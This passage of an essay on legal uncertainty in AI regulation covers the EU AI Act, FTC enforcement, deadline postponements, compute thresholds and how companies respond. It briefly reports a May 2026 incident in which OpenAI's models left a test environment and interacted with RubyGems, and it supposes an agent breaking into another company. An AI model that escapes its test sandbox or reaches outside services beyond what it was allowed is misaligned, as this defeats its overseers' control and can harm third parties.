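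The dispute about whether the Act covers internal models extends to these tests. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. According to Constantin, some lawyers reply that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

Even if the Commission is right, its strongest powers would achieve little against a research model that never leaves the company, because it can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin makes a point related to Soares's, that a provider can say it has shut down the offending model and is now using another. Pandit suggests that regulators clarify which precautions they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved the problem. Publishing that clarification would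 help the laboratory more than another round of confidential questions.

### The American alternative: one old prohibition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating AI companies under a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law.

This ban applies to most companies, so coverage is rarely in dispute, and the FTC doesn't have to establish how much compute a model took to train or whether the company had released it. But its requirements are far less certain. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh.

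The FTC has faced this problem before, in data security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment card details from more than 600,000 customers. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never specified what security the law required. In *FTC v Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court rejected the argument, holding that Wyndham needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall within the statute. The court noted that the FTC had published a guide to good practice and complaints against other companies, and that by the third break-in Wyndham had little reason to be surprised that its security might be found inadequate.

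In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), a different appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to adopt a "reasonable" security programme, because the order didn't tell the company what to do. LabMD had exposed the records of about 9,300 patients through file-sharing software. Under these two rulings, a regulator can accuse a company under a vague statute, but any order it then issues must be specific.

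The FTC usually can't obtain a civil penalty for a first breach of the general ban. Instead it obtains an order, and the company pays a penalty if it violates that order. This is more lenient toward a provider facing an uncertain duty than the AI Act, which allows a large fine for a first breach. But it also means that the company may pay very little for injuring its first victims.

For AI companies, the ban on deception is easier to predict than the ban on unfairness. A laboratory that advertises isolated tests while leaving its machines connected to the internet can tell that its claim is deceptive. Unfairness is harder to apply to an agent that breaks into another company, because the statute requires injury to consumers. The FTC would have a better case if the agent had exposed customers' data. Until the FTC files a complaint, settles, or explains why it closed the investigation, other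 providers can learn little beyond the fact that the FTC is interested in them.

### When legislators change the rules

Legislators may change when a duty applies after a provider has worked out what it requires. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU's omnibus amendments postponed them by 16 months, to December 2027, and postponed the rules for AI inside regulated products by a year. Governments were also behind schedule. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their national contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

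The postponement spared companies from having to comply without technical standards, but it also rewarded those that had not prepared. Suppose that preparing steadily costs a company 10, and that rushing at the last minute costs 15. If legislators postpone the duty, a company that waited can still prepare steadily for 10, while one that prepared early has to spend another 4 on revisions. Let p be the chance of a postponement:

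Expected cost of preparing early = 10 + 4p

Expected cost of waiting = 15(1 − p) + 10p = 15 − 5p

Waiting is cheaper once p exceeds 5/9, or about 56 percent. The numbers are invented, but each postponement gives companies a reason to raise their estimate of p, so fewer will prepare for the next deadline. Meanwhile, job applicants wait longer for the protection.

The negotiators rejected an earlier proposal to start the high-risk duties only when the standards were ready. Slaughter and May warn that companies could now approach a fixed deadline without good guidance. A fixed date still seems better for planning, since a company can't schedule work around an event that depends on a committee. A rule requiring final guidance at least a year before the duty starts would make it better still. Such early notice is possible. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on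 a template for assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights, more than ten months before the duty to use it begins.

#### Moving the compute threshold

The Commission can change the systemic-risk threshold by delegated act, without a new statute. The European Parliament or the Council then normally has three months to object, and can extend this by another three, so providers get some notice.

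The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the current threshold of 10²⁵. If the Commission halved the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, the model would become a systemic-risk model even though nobody had altered it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the 400-billion-parameter model, at 3.6 × 10²⁵, would no longer be presumed to be a systemic-risk model. A provider can calculate whether its model exceeds any given threshold, but when it plans a training run it can't be sure which threshold will apply after release.

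#### Retroactivity and legitimate expectations

EU law gives providers some protection against such changes. A new rule generally can't apply to conduct that took place before its publication. The principle is strictest for punishment, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence.

The principle of legitimate expectations protects people whom the authorities have led to rely on the existing law. In the late 1970s, the European Community paid dairy farmers to stop selling milk for several years. When a Dutch farmer named Mulder wanted to start again in 1984, officials refused him a production quota because he had sold no milk in the year they used to calculate it. In 1988 the Court of Justice held the quota rules invalid to the extent that they excluded such farmers, who could not have expected to be excluded when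 they accepted the payment.

Neither principle prevents the law from changing. A lower compute threshold could apply to a model already on the market, provided that it created duties only for the future. The provider's best argument would be for time to adapt, as in *Test Claimants*. Companies can't count on lenient fines either. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel complained that the Commission had adopted a harsher method of calculating fines after they broke the law. The Court of Justice held that they should have foreseen that fines might rise.

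These principles may soon matter to OpenAI. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that the company did not submit a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already existed in May, but the Commission's power to fine began only on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for not reporting in May would be retroactive. The Commission could answer that the breach continued for as long as the report was missing, and that the fine covered only the period after 2 August. A fine limited to that period seems safer, though the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers tests.

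### How companies respond to unclear duties

Companies often say that legal uncertainty drives away investment. In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the EU asking it to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The letter shows what they wanted, but it contains no measurement of any effect on investment.

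Surveys are a little more informative. For the *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), the German organisation appliedAI and several AI associations questioned 113 European AI start-ups. Half expected the Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16 percent were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. However, the start-ups were giving opinions about a draft law, the organisations running the survey had an interest in the answer, and a company that considers moving may not do so.

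A second appliedAI project, *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), measured uncertainty more directly by trying to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found that 18 percent were high-risk and 42 percent were not, but the classification of the remaining 40 percent was unclear. That is a poor result under the standard in *Rosneft*, which tolerates doubt in borderline cases. However, the sample was not random, and legislators later changed the classification rules.

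The best evidence on how companies behave comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018 with many open terms and high maximum fines. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies. They tended to keep the largest ones, so the market became more concentrated. By the end of 2018, the sites were using as many suppliers as before. One plausible explanation is that they cut back while they feared fines and relaxed when few arrived. AI providers could do the same if the Commission's requests lead to nothing.

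*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, found a larger effect among 4.1 million apps on Google's store. About a third of existing apps left the market after the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. These measured effects are much more serious than a survey answer. But the study can't separate the losses caused by unclear wording from those caused by the cost of duties that everyone understood, so a clearer GDPR might have driven out many of the same apps.

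There is less evidence so far about the AI Act itself. Slaughter and May mentions one observable response, Anthropic's decision to watermark its models' text worldwide, which the company linked to the Act's new labelling duty. The firm suggests that Anthropic may have done this worldwide because running a separate version for Europe would have needed too much computing power. It also predicts that some providers will delay features or withhold them from European customers.

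#### Is some uncertainty useful?

*Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that legislators can't remove all uncertainty in advance and that a moderate amount helps regulators learn. Its main example is a small company developing recruitment software in a regulatory sandbox, an arrangement for testing a product under an authority's supervision. The Act requires robustness and human oversight, but neither the company nor the authority knows exactly what that means for this product. They try tests, argue about the results and adjust both the software and their reading of the law. If officials had fixed a detailed test at the start, nobody would have found out whether it measured the right thing. The company and the authority then write a joint report, which other authorities can use when they draft guidance or standards.

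The paper is a conceptual analysis and does not measure these effects, but it cites exercises in which companies tried to apply draft rules. One exercise, with more than fifty companies, ran on Open Loop, a programme that Meta supports. It found problems with the clarity of the duties on risk management, transparency and human oversight. In a separate workshop on human oversight, participants complained about vague wording but valued that it allowed for different views.

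The argument is convincing for sandboxes, where the company gets help in return for accepting uncertainty and others can benefit from the report. It is less convincing for the AI Office's confidential dialogues with large providers, where officials may learn a great deal that nobody else finds out. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues also want uncertainty to stay "within reasonable bounds", but do not say how to tell when it has exceeded them.

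### A checklist for growing certainty

The following signs can help a provider, legislator or researcher judge whether a regime is becoming more certain:

| Sign | What to check | The AI Act's rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions | Does the regulator explain why it fined a company or closed a case? | No breach or fine in the Commission's November account |
| Fewer disputes over coverage | Do lawyers argue about what the duty requires, or still about whether it applies? | Still unsettled for models in testing |
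| Shared answers | Do conclusions from private dialogues reach other companies? | Dialogues are mostly confidential |
| Advance notice | How long before a duty begins does the final text appear? | Weeks for the omnibus; probably months for the rights template |
| Stable dates | How often do legislators move deadlines? | One major postponement, for high-risk uses |
| Guidance that lasts | Do courts accept the regulator's reading? | Courts have yet to test the guidelines |
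| Predictable penalties | Can a company estimate a fine from earlier cases? | Only the maximum is known |
| Agreement among experts | Do lawyers who read the same facts reach the same answer? | Doubt about 40 percent of systems in the 2023 exercise, under the draft Act |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Disputes over coverage can become rarer because the law is clearer, because companies have left the market, or because the regulator has stopped asking questions. An absence of fines can mean good compliance or weak enforcement.

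Agreement among experts is harder to misread and would be cheap to measure every year. A university could give twenty lawyers the same short cases, such as the laboratory with the internet connection or the company that fine-tunes a model on hateful text, and ask each who owes which duty. If 11 lawyers gave one answer and 9 gave another, the law would be unclear on that point, however much guidance the Commission had published, and if 18 agreed the following year, it would have become clearer.
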